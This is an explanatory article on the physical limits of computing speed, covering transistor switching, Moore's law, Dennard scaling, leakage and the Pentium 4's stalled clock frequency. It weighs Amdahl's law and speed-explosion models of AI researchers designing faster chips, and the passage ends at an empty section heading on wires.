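# Hardware limits on computing speed, and whether faster computers speed up science

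## What computing speed is and how it could affect research

Computing speed is the rate at which a machine carries out calculations. For most of the history of electronics, it rose because engineers kept making the machine's switches smaller, and the rise was steady enough that forecasters based arguments on it. The basic argument is that smaller switches make faster computers and faster computers do research faster, so discovery should speed up as hardware does. A bolder version adds a feedback loop called the speed explosion, in which researchers who run on computers design faster computers, which in turn make the researchers run faster.

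The connection between faster computers and faster research is weaker than it looks. A computer can be "faster" in at least four senses, and over the past twenty years these have stopped improving together. A research project also usually involves a good deal of work besides computation, which a better chip does not shorten.

### Switches, logic and the clock

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch and the basic element of a chip. In the most common kind, current can flow between two terminals, the source and the drain. A third terminal, the gate, sits over the gap between them, separated from it by a very thin layer of insulation. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Annotated Slides*, raising the gate voltage past a threshold (around half a volt in a modern process) pulls electrons into the gap, where they form a channel that conducts current. The channel disappears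 when the voltage drops below the threshold again.

That describes an n-type transistor, which is on when its gate voltage is high. A p-type transistor is on when its gate voltage is low. CMOS, the standard way of building digital logic, uses the two types in complementary pairs. Suppose a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. An inverter has a p-type transistor between the power supply and an output wire, and an n-type transistor between the same wire and ground, with one input feeding both. An input of 1 connects the output to ground, giving 0, and an input of 0 connects it to the supply, giving 1. A NAND circuit can be built from four transistors, and its output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. NAND circuits alone, if there are enough of them, can compute any logical function, including addition and multiplication.

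Switching takes time because the output wire and the transistors it feeds hold electric charge, which has to drain away or build up through the resistance of the switch before the voltage counts as a new 0 or 1. These delays add up when a signal passes through several circuits in a row. In an example from the MIT notes, each NAND circuit takes 4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and the longest path runs through three of them, so the output is reliable only after 12 nanoseconds.

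Designers place storage elements called registers between blocks of logic and drive them all with a clock, a signal that ticks at regular intervals. At each tick, the registers capture the finished results and pass them to the next block. The gap between ticks must be at least as long as the delay of the slowest block, and the clock frequency is one divided by that gap. If the slowest block takes 12 nanoseconds, the clock can tick about 83 million times a second. A processor at 3 gigahertz, or 3 billion ticks a second, has a third of a nanosecond between ticks. Designers can raise the frequency by using faster transistors or by putting fewer of them between registers.

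### Four meanings of speed

Clock frequency is the easiest kind of speed to quote and probably the least informative, because processors differ in how much work they do per clock cycle. Serial speed is how fast a processor runs a chain of steps when each step needs the result of the one before. Throughput is the total number of operations per second across all the units working in parallel. Latency is the time between asking for a result and getting it.

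MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance Measures* (2017) uses laundry to distinguish throughput, the rate at which work is finished, from latency, the time one job takes from start to finish. A washer takes 30 minutes and a dryer takes 60. Someone who finishes each load before starting the next gets a load every 90 minutes. Someone who washes the second load while the first one dries gets a load every 60 minutes, but each load now takes 120 minutes because the two machines move in lockstep at the dryer's pace. Adding a second dryer brings the output to a load every 30 minutes, with each load back at 90. This is three times the throughput of doing one load at a time, with the same latency. Similarly, splitting a circuit's calculation into stages can raise throughput a great deal, but it never lowers latency.

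Computing speed for scientific work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Multiplying two numbers is one such operation. People often write the rate as "flop/s" with a prefix, such as tera (a trillion), peta (a thousand trillion) or exa (a million trillion). According to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*, a person doing one calculation per second would need more than 31,000 years to do what a one-teraflop machine does in one second.

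The top-ranked supercomputer in 2026 had about 2,100 times the throughput of the one in 2008, at about half the clock frequency. In June 2008, TOP500 (2008), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful machines, put Roadrunner first. IBM had built it for Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, and it was the first machine on the list to pass one petaflop/s. It reached 1.026 petaflop/s with 122,400 cores (a core is a unit that runs its own stream of instructions), and its main chips ran at 3.2 gigahertz. Eighteen years later, LineShine, in Shenzhen, led TOP500 (2026) at 2.198 exaflop/s, with 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 gigahertz.

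The gain comes from roughly 113 times as many cores, each doing about 19 times as much arithmetic per second. A LineShine core averages around 100 operations per tick, against fewer than 3 for a Roadrunner core. This is possible only because the core works on many numbers at once, so the improvement inside each core also comes from parallelism.

A calculation that consists of one long chain of dependent steps gains almost nothing from this. Based on clock frequency alone, it would run at half speed on the newer machine. Cores now complete more dependent steps per tick, so its speed has probably stayed about the same, but it has not increased by anything close to a factor of 2,100. *Dennard scaling*, a set of notes on supercomputer hardware, states that current technology offers no hope of designing a single core much faster than the one in an ordinary PC. The reason is that Dennard scaling,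 the rule under which smaller transistors ran faster at constant power per unit of area, broke down around 2006.

Even the 2,100 is something of a best case, because TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations, a problem that divides up well among processors. On a second benchmark, HPCG, which depends much more on moving data between memory and processors, LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s, 1% of its TOP500 speed.

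### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a remark about cost by Gordon Moore, who was running research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. He estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip in 1965, saw that this number had been doubling every year, and projected that it would be 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the projection came true, and in 1975 Moore lowered his projected rate to a doubling every two years.

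Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not their speed. Moore did say that shrinking a circuit's dimensions lets it run faster for the same power per unit area, but that was a separate claim about physics, and it later failed while transistor counts kept rising. The museum describes the doubling as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry adopted the trend as a target and engineers worked to meet it. The doubling is not a law of nature, and it lasts only as long as someone can find the money and methods to continue it.

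The growth in transistor counts also doesn't fully explain how much faster supercomputers have become. Doubling every two years for 18 years would multiply the transistors on a chip by 512, but throughput rose 2,100-fold from Roadrunner to LineShine. This rough comparison suggests that something else contributed. Part of the rise came from building a bigger machine, which draws 18 times as much electricity as Roadrunner did.

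### Three routes from hardware to discovery

The most familiar way for faster computers to affect research is by letting scientists run finer simulations, search larger sets of candidates and analyse more data. For example, *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson, 2008) reported that the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons paid around $130 million for Roadrunner, mainly to simulate nuclear reactions, because underground nuclear tests had stopped. The simulations partly replaced those tests. This use of computers depends mostly on throughput, and human researchers still choose the questions and interpret the answers.

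Second, AI systems could do the research, and faster hardware could let them work through problems faster. If a system takes a million dependent steps to work through a problem, doubling the hardware's serial speed halves the time this takes. Higher throughput helps only to the extent that the work within each step can be done in parallel, so the stagnation of serial speed matters much more in this case than in the others.

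Faster computing could also let more AI systems work at once. A data centre with a thousand times the throughput can run roughly a thousand times as many copies of the same system, each no faster than before. The extra copies help when there are many separate ideas to try, but if each idea builds on the result of the last, most of the copies have nothing useful to do.

In practice the routes combine. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical civilisation full of copies of Marie Curie, John von Neumann and other outstanding people, all running at 10,000 times human speed. It acknowledges that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, and illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times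 as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

### Amdahl's law

The general form of the shopping trip is Amdahl's law. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. Let p be the fraction of that time spent on the part that is about to get faster, and let s be the factor by which it does. The rest of the job still takes 1 − p, and the improved part now takes p/s. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the speedup S of the whole job is the old time divided by the new:

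S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). This upper limit depends only on the part of the job that isn't sped up.

Suppose a research project spends six months on computation and four on everything else, such as getting funds, building apparatus, waiting for samples and debating what the results mean. If a new machine makes the computation 1,000 times faster, the six months shrink to between four and five hours, but the rest still takes four months. The whole project now takes just over four months instead of ten, an overall speedup of S = 1/(0.4 + 0.0006), or about 2.5. A machine only ten times faster would already give a speedup of about 2.2.

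| Share of the project that is computation | Computation 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Once the computation takes a few hours, the remaining four months are the bottleneck, the step that limits the project's pace. Halving them would double the project's speed again, which no faster computer could do.

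Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer, argued against people who thought the future lay in connecting many processors together (Amdahl, 1967). He reported that about 40% of the instructions in real production runs went on managing data, or "housekeeping", and that this work appeared to be sequential. Special-purpose machines might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third of its original size. He concluded that housekeeping would limit the speedup from parallel hardware to five to seven times. The paper contains no equations, and later writers supplied the formula for this limit.

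Twenty-one years later, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) described three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories whose speedups were far greater than the limit seemed to allow. Only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work in these programs was serial, and for a machine with 1,024 processors the formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The Sandia team reported 1,016 to 1,021. The formula's arithmetic still held, but the team had let the problem grow with the machine. The parallel part of a simulation expands as users ask for a finer grid or more time steps, while the serial part stays about the same size. Gustafson argued that users given a more powerful computer keep the running time fixed and enlarge the problem.

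That is a good answer to Amdahl's pessimism about parallel machines, but it only partly supports the claim that faster computers speed up science. Doing 1,000 times as much work in a week is different from finishing the original week's work 1,000 times sooner. Whether the larger calculation is worth much more than the smaller one depends on the field, and the formula doesn't account for that.

Researchers can also get past the ceiling by changing p. The formula treats the division of the project as fixed, but they can redraw it. If Anyone Builds It argues that a sufficiently capable AI would do this constantly, by finding answers in old observations, replacing a slow test with a quick one, or running many unreliable tests in parallel. People already make similar adjustments. Engineers write half-working software and then fix it because testing is cheap, but they think for much longer before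 launching a space probe because testing one is expensive.

The essay's main historical example, the Human Genome Project, is weaker support than it first appears. The project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, an overall speedup of about 1.15. More importantly, most of the mapping took place in the final two years, with better methods and equipment, so people overcame the bottleneck once they had worked on it for long enough. How often thought can replace an experiment surely varies between fields, so it seems unwise to assume one value for all of them.

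The argument that faster hardware will speed up discovery therefore depends on two questions: first, whether hardware can keep getting faster, and in which of the four senses; and second, whether research speeds up when it does. These questions require different evidence.

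## The argument that faster computers would design ever faster computers

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models the feedback between computers and research with a pair of equations. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, expected machines to reach human ability in mathematics and science, and he wanted to know how quickly computing would improve after that. He estimated that the cost of a given amount of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace depended on the number of people working on computers. If there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years instead.

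### Solomonoff's equations

The size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, is c, and the computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both equal 1 at the start and change over time t, measured in years. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole starting community in one year at the starting price.

dc/dt = R x

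d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first equation, the community grows faster when a dollar buys more computing. The left side of the second is the proportional growth rate of x, which rises with the size of the community. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that x doubles every four years if the community stays at its starting size.

To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = A c x. Since R x equals dc/dt, this becomes dx/dt = (A/R) c (dc/dt), and integrating from the starting values gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting that into the first equation leaves c on its own:

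dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to c², rather than to c as in exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same time. A community twice the size grows about four times as fast, so its next doubling takes about half as long. The doubling times therefore add up to a finite total, and c passes every finite value before some date T.

T is the integral of dc / (A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. Solomonoff gave T as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Direct integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so his figures are one or two months too high, but this doesn't affect the argument.

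Nearly all the growth comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the community doubles in 5.3 years, reaches ten times its starting size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, and becomes infinite about six weeks later. If the artificial researchers did nothing to improve computers and costs kept halving every four years, the same spending would produce a community only 4.3 times its starting size after eleven years.

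Solomonoff arrived at R = 0.1 by guessing at prices. He put the hardware for one human-equivalent machine at $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. With spending of $10 million a year, the infinity would come about 51 years after he wrote.

He didn't believe in the infinity, noting that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. He thought the critical assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially. Until then, that decline had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that counting on undiscovered ones was a matter of faith.

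### From more researchers to faster ones

Nobody in Solomonoff's equations thinks any faster. Cheaper computing buys more researchers, so the loop runs on throughput per dollar. The better-known version of the argument uses speed, and it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who put it in a few lines in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Two years after AI systems match human researchers, their speed doubles. They then need only one calendar year for the next two years' work, then six months, and so on:

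2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The economist Robin Hanson objected almost at once in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Hanson 1996), a message to a mailing list. He argued that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. A day later, in the same thread, Leitl (1996) argued that computer power was no longer doubling every two calendar years, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Clock frequency did stop doubling at that rate, but about a decade later.

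Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, rewrote the idea as a differential equation. Let y be the total subjective time that researchers have spent. For human researchers, subjective time passes at the same rate as calendar time, so the record of computer speed growing as e^t fits equally well with speed growing as e^y. The two come apart once the researchers run on the computers, because computer speed is then also the rate at which they experience time:

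dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Computer speed is 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches C. With a two-year doubling time, this happens after 2.9 years, instead of 4 in the 1996 series, because the researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately rather than waiting for a full doubling.

Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to illustrate strong feedback. To get the equation, he had to assume that the customers and investors ran on the same chips as the researchers, that everyone had robots and sensors that improved at the same pace, and that there were no physical limits. He also thought minds that were only faster were less interesting than smarter ones.

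Yudkowsky (2013) kept a weaker version of the claim in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that progress in chips should depend on the work engineers do rather than on calendar time, so faster engineers should mean faster progress. Minds running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if they still took eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. This is persuasive for the thinking involved, but the overall speedup depends on how much of the eighteen months is spent thinking.

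### Speed and intelligence

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. He pointed out that processors could get faster without the minds running on them becoming more intelligent, and that minds could become more intelligent without faster processors.

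Increases in speed and intelligence would reinforce each other if both happened. In Chalmers's example, each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could go on indefinitely, infinitely many generations would be built within four calendar years, and the 10% gains would compound without limit. He accepted that the laws of physics rule this out, but thought speed and intelligence might still end up far beyond human levels.

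A speed explosion might go unnoticed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a society of simulated people whose minds and surroundings all speed up by the same factor. The only change they would notice is that the outside world, if they could see it, would appear to slow down. Outsiders could at first record the society and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind, and eventually the activity might look like noise to them. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion for either group.

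The more relevant case for research is a thinker that speeds up while its surroundings don't. Hutter argued that such an agent can reflect longer on each observation but gets fewer observations per subjective hour. Its decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a limit, since a fixed amount of information may have only so much to teach. A chip engineer's observations include measurements on test chips, which would not arrive sooner just because the engineer thought faster.

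### Engineers who already use computers

Chip engineers have used computers for decades, so a weak form of the loop already exists. To gauge its strength, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in a 2008 essay about Intel, the processor manufacturer. He imagined that its engineers could use only computers from 1998, or that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could run the machines but not learn how they worked. He guessed that neither change would have much effect, because he doubted that a lack of computing power was holding the engineers back. He thought the doubling time might rise from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers, or fall to seventeen with the newer ones.

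Some of the essay's readers disagreed, arguing that chip design needs heavy simulation. The best-informed reply came from Jed, a commenter who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods. Engineers simulate the physics of a circuit to find the slow signal paths that limit a chip's clock frequency, and better simulations let them work with smaller safety margins. Jed roughly guessed that Intel would complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he hadn't known how much depended on physical simulation.

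Jed assumed that extra computing power would have no effect on the development of manufacturing processes, because it involves a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would go no faster. Since the manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, Intel could have tried far more designs, and probably much stranger ones, but with the same number of transistors. This is one person's recollection in a comment thread, but it suggests that both sides were partly right, since faster computers speed up design a great deal and Moore's law, strictly defined, much less.

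He also mentioned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so the growth in computing power had gone into handling complexity. This is a problem for dy/dt = e^y, because the historical trend comes from engineers who thought at a constant speed while their computers improved, so each hour of thought came with more simulation every year. Engineers who ran on the same chips as their simulations would lose this advantage. In their own time, simulating an equally complex chip would take as long as before, and simulating a more complex one would take longer. Their progress per subjective year would probably fall below the historical rate, and it would fall further if the simulations needed more computation.

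### Diminishing returns

Hanson's second objection from 1996 was that a year of research may not keep producing the same proportional improvement. The research behind Moore's law has become less productive in this way. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues explain the calculation in an earlier version of the paper (2017). They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while transistor counts grew at a steady 35% a year. Progress per researcher therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Depending on whose spending is counted,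 the total fall ranges from a factor of 8 on the narrowest measure to 26 on the broadest.

It is tempting to conclude that there can be no explosion. To check, diminishing returns can go into Solomonoff's second equation:

d(ln x)/dt = A c^λ x^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers gives less than double the progress, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. The larger β is, the more each improvement in x slows the next. Solomonoff's original version has λ = 1 and β = 0.

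The same steps as before show that, when c is large, x grows in proportion to c raised to the power (1 + λ)/(1 + β). The community's growth rate, dc/dt = R x, therefore follows the same power. If λ is greater than β, the power is above 1 and c still reaches infinity in finite time. If λ equals β, the power is exactly 1 and c grows exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives equations that lead to the same condition for divergence in a related case, in which AI researchers improve the efficiency of a fixed stock of computing power.

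Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for Moore's law, which is the 7% annual fall in research productivity divided by the 35% annual growth in transistor counts. This is the lowest value they found in any of the areas where research was getting harder. For the US economy as a whole they estimated 3.4. Here is what Solomonoff's model gives for R = 0.1 and λ = 1:

| β | Growth rate rises with c to the power | Outcome |
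|---|---|---|
| 0 (Solomonoff) | 2 | Infinite after 11.0 years |
| 0.2 (Moore's law) | 1.67 | Infinite after 14.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | Infinite after 25.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | Exponential, eventually doubling every 5.3 years |
| 3.4 (US economy) | 0.45 | Slower than exponential |

So the 18-fold rise in research effort only delays the explosion, by less than four years. The number of transistors on a chip grew about five times as fast as research effort. If chips could do the research, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the difficulty does.

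Choosing a lower λ doesn't change this by itself. If crowding caused some of the past fall in productivity, harder ideas caused less of it, so the estimate of β falls in proportion to λ. The historical record fixes only the ratio of λ to β, at about 5, and the model diverges for any ratio above 1.

A more serious worry is that sudden growth in the number of researchers might worsen crowding. Bloom and colleagues suggested that duplication would be a bigger problem if research doubled in a single year than if it grew gradually. In Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, the community goes from ten times to a hundred times its starting size in about a year, whereas semiconductor research took four decades to grow 18-fold. Nobody has data on growth as fast as the model's. Solomonoff expected the opposite effect, arguing in an afterthought to his paper that a machine n times larger would be much more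 than n times as productive, because its parts would communicate far better than separate scientists do.

Returns could also diminish more steeply than these formulas allow. A 2018 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considered machines whose rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of their intelligence. Their intelligence would then rise only slightly faster than linearly. The post cited computer chess as evidence, since skill ratings there have climbed linearly for more than thirty years despite exponential growth in computing power.

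Ord explains that this evidence is problematic because chess ratings are themselves logarithms. The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. It is hard to say which scale is right for intelligence. Computing speed has a natural scale, operations per second, so the logarithmic objection applies more to an intelligence explosion than to a speed explosion.

### Factories and other delays

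In all these equations, each improvement feeds back without delay. In reality, people have to design, manufacture and install a new chip before researchers can use it. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Suppose each generation takes the same amount of subjective work. If the nth generation of computers is n times as fast as the first, the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., a series whose sum grows without limit, so there is no explosion. If it is n² times as fast, the times shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., which has a finite sum. Ord credits this refinement to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Modest but steady hardware improvement would therefore be enough for a speed explosion, without exponential progress, provided that every part of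 the loop speeds up with the researchers.

If one part of the process doesn't speed up, computing speed never becomes infinite. Suppose a doubling takes 24 months, with 18 spent on thinking and computing and 6 on factory work that never gets faster. The next doubling takes 9 + 6 = 15 months, the one after it 10.5, and later ones approach 6. Ten doublings take about eight years instead of twenty, and from then on speed would double about every six months. The researchers would by then be running about a thousand times faster than at the start, so each six-month wait would feel to them like 500 years.

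They would presumably spend some of that time looking for ways to shorten the wait. Ord thinks they could cut generation times substantially but not arbitrarily close to zero. He estimates that the loop would take decades for a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on today's chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays in different AI feedback loops and concludes that chip production probably has the longest.

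Chip factories also need money, which faster thinking doesn't directly supply. Solomonoff assumed constant spending. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that higher economic output would pay for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. By Ord's reasoning, though, real growth could follow such a path only while the delays kept shrinking.

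The theory is clearer than the evidence on whether AI already shortens the chip loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions chips and chip-design tools as an existing feedback loop, but also lists computer hardware among the fields where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken far more research labour. Ord names better chip designs and better manufacturing processes as two ways AI could feed back into hardware, but his examples of AI already helping to build AI are all software: training methods, a matrix-multiplication algorithm, code and automated experiments. None of this measures how much time AI saves between the start of a chip design and a working chip. If Jed was right about Intel, AI that helps only with design would give the industry more and better designs for each manufacturing process, but wouldn't bring the next process much sooner.

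Yudkowsky's version of the loop also depends on serial speed, which has stagnated. He answered in 2008 that brains are highly parallel, so a simulated brain could speed up on parallel hardware until all the parts that could run at the same time were doing so. After that, more transistors would make it possible to run more researchers but not to run each one faster. The loop would then be the same as Solomonoff's, which depends on how well a rapidly growing group of researchers can divide up the work.

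## Why clock frequency stopped rising around 2005

Serial speed stagnated mainly because clock frequency did. Gruener noted in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that the frequency of Intel's PC processors had risen more than 750-fold, from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004. That is about 30% a year. At that rate, frequency would have reached roughly 750 GHz by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year ran at 6.2 GHz.

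### The Pentium 4

Intel's Pentium 4, which went on sale in November 2000, used a design called NetBurst, which favoured a high frequency over doing more work per tick. It split the handling of each instruction into many short stages, with little logic between registers. In August 2001, the day after a 2 GHz version came out, Intel executive Paul Otellini told developers that the company was convinced the design would scale to 10 GHz over its lifetime (Otellini, 2001, *Keynote Transcript*).

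Outsiders found this plausible. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt*, an early article on a hardware-review site, predicted that chips would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years, because the clock frequency of Intel's previous design was on course to increase nearly ninefold over its lifetime. The forecast also assumed that the chips would run at about 0.85 volts, which proved wrong.

At first the plan worked, and the Pentium 4 reached 3.06 GHz in November 2002 (Intel, 2002). A later version, Prescott, had smaller transistors made with a new 90-nanometre process, but they brought no extra frequency. The launch announcement lists Prescott chips at 2.8 to 3.4 GHz, along with a new 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 made with the older 130-nanometre process and sold at the same price as the fastest Prescott (Intel, 2004).

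In an early 2005 case study, AnandTech called Intel's Prescott chip a failure. Intel had expected it to reach 5 GHz, but it only got to 3.8 GHz after numerous revisions. At that speed it gave off up to 115 watts of heat, 35 to 50% of it from leakage, which is current that flows without doing any useful switching. The chip's simplest adding circuits ran at 7.6 GHz, twice the main clock. AnandTech thought they made the heat problem worse, because running them faster meant raising the voltage of the whole chip.

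Prescott's successor, Tejas, was due in 2005. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"* reported on 7 May 2004 that Intel had dropped it, along with a related server chip, to concentrate on processors with two cores. A spokesperson said Intel was reprioritising resources. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and continued difficulty in making high-frequency chips on the 90-nanometre process.

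In October, Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4. In Internet News' *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*, a spokesman said that Intel could manufacture the chip but would need more resources to do so in high volume. So 4 GHz was not a physical limit, but reaching it would have produced too much heat and taken too much engineering effort to justify a 5% gain over 3.8 GHz.

### The power equation

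The heat from switching follows a simple formula:

P = C V² f

The power a chip uses for switching is P = CV²f, where V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and C is the capacitance that the chip charges and discharges in each clock cycle. Capacitance is the amount of charge the chip's wires and gates hold per volt. Each cycle turns an energy of CV² into heat, and this happens f times a second. Higher frequencies usually also need a higher voltage, because transistors switch faster at higher voltages. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power grows with the cube of the frequency.

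In 1974, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* how to shrink a transistor without running into this problem. Every dimension is divided by a factor k, and so is the voltage. The area of the gate falls by k² while its insulation gets thinner by k, so the capacitance falls by k. The current also falls by k. The switching time is the charge to be moved, CV, divided by the current, so it falls by k and the frequency can rise by k. Power per transistor falls to (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k² of its old value. Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of the old area, so the power per unit area stays the same.

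| Quantity | Voltage divided by k | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage, V | 1/k | 1 |
| Frequency, f | k | k |
| Power per transistor, CV²f | 1/k² | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 1/k² | 1/k² |
| Power per unit area | 1 | k² |

With k = 1.4, a typical value for one generation, a chip of the same size gets twice as many transistors and a 40% higher frequency for the same heat. If the voltage stays fixed while the frequency rises by 40%, the heat doubles each generation and is about 30 times as high after five. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) derives the same square law for fixed voltage and calls the result a severe cooling challenge.

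The industry never followed the 1974 scaling rules exactly. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, chips stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, and the voltage started to fall in step with transistor size only after that. Frequency roughly doubled with each generation instead of rising by 40%. The rest of the increase came largely from design changes such as deeper pipelines, which put less logic between registers. These changes helped raise power density about 30-fold. They also had a limit, because each pipeline stage needs some logic to do anything useful. Frequency growth would therefore probably have slowed even if the voltage had kept falling.

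### Leakage and the threshold voltage

The supply voltage stopped falling because transistors never switch off completely. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, so lowering the supply without losing speed means lowering the threshold too. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through transistors that are supposed to be off.

In the off state, the gate maintains an energy barrier between source and drain. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over it. The number that do falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, so the leakage current is proportional to

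10^(−V_th / S), where S = 2.3 × k_B T / q

V_th is the threshold voltage, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature k_B T / q is about 26 millivolts, so S is about 60 millivolts. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts therefore raises the leakage tenfold. None of the quantities in S depends on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce S.

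Ideally, a tenfold change in leakage takes 60 millivolts. Horowitz and colleagues estimated that a hundredfold change takes about 160 millivolts, or 80 for each factor of ten. At that rate, halving a threshold of 0.3 volts would multiply the leakage by about 75. Each new generation also doubles the number of transistors that leak.

An efficient chip still leaks some power. Horowitz and colleagues explain that designers choose the threshold voltage that minimises total power at a given speed, and that leakage is then about 30% of switching power. Energy varies by less than 10% when leakage is anywhere between 20% and 100% of switching power. Prescott's leakage was 35 to 50% of its total power, or about 54 to 100% of its switching power. This is high but still within that range, which suggests that a better choice of threshold would not have saved the chip.

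Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a newspaper report, described the thinnest parts of transistors as five or six layers of atoms thick. Electrons can tunnel through layers this thin. Intel expected new insulating materials to cut gate leakage more than a hundredfold, because they could be thicker for the same electrical effect. AnandTech concluded that leakage would not stop progress. That was right about transistor size, since the new materials arrived in 2007 and transistors kept shrinking, but the materials did not change the 60-millivolt limit.

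By 2010, supply voltages were stuck at about 1 volt, according to Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010). From the mid-1990s, the industry had followed a rule of about 10 volts per micrometre of transistor size, which would have put a 45-nanometre chip at 0.45 volts. At 1 volt, each switch used about five times as much energy as it would have at 0.45 volts.

Sources date the end of frequency growth to around 2005 (Physics Today) or 2007 (The Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*). Voltage reductions had begun to stall earlier, with the 130-nanometre generation before Prescott.

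### Wires and the speed of light

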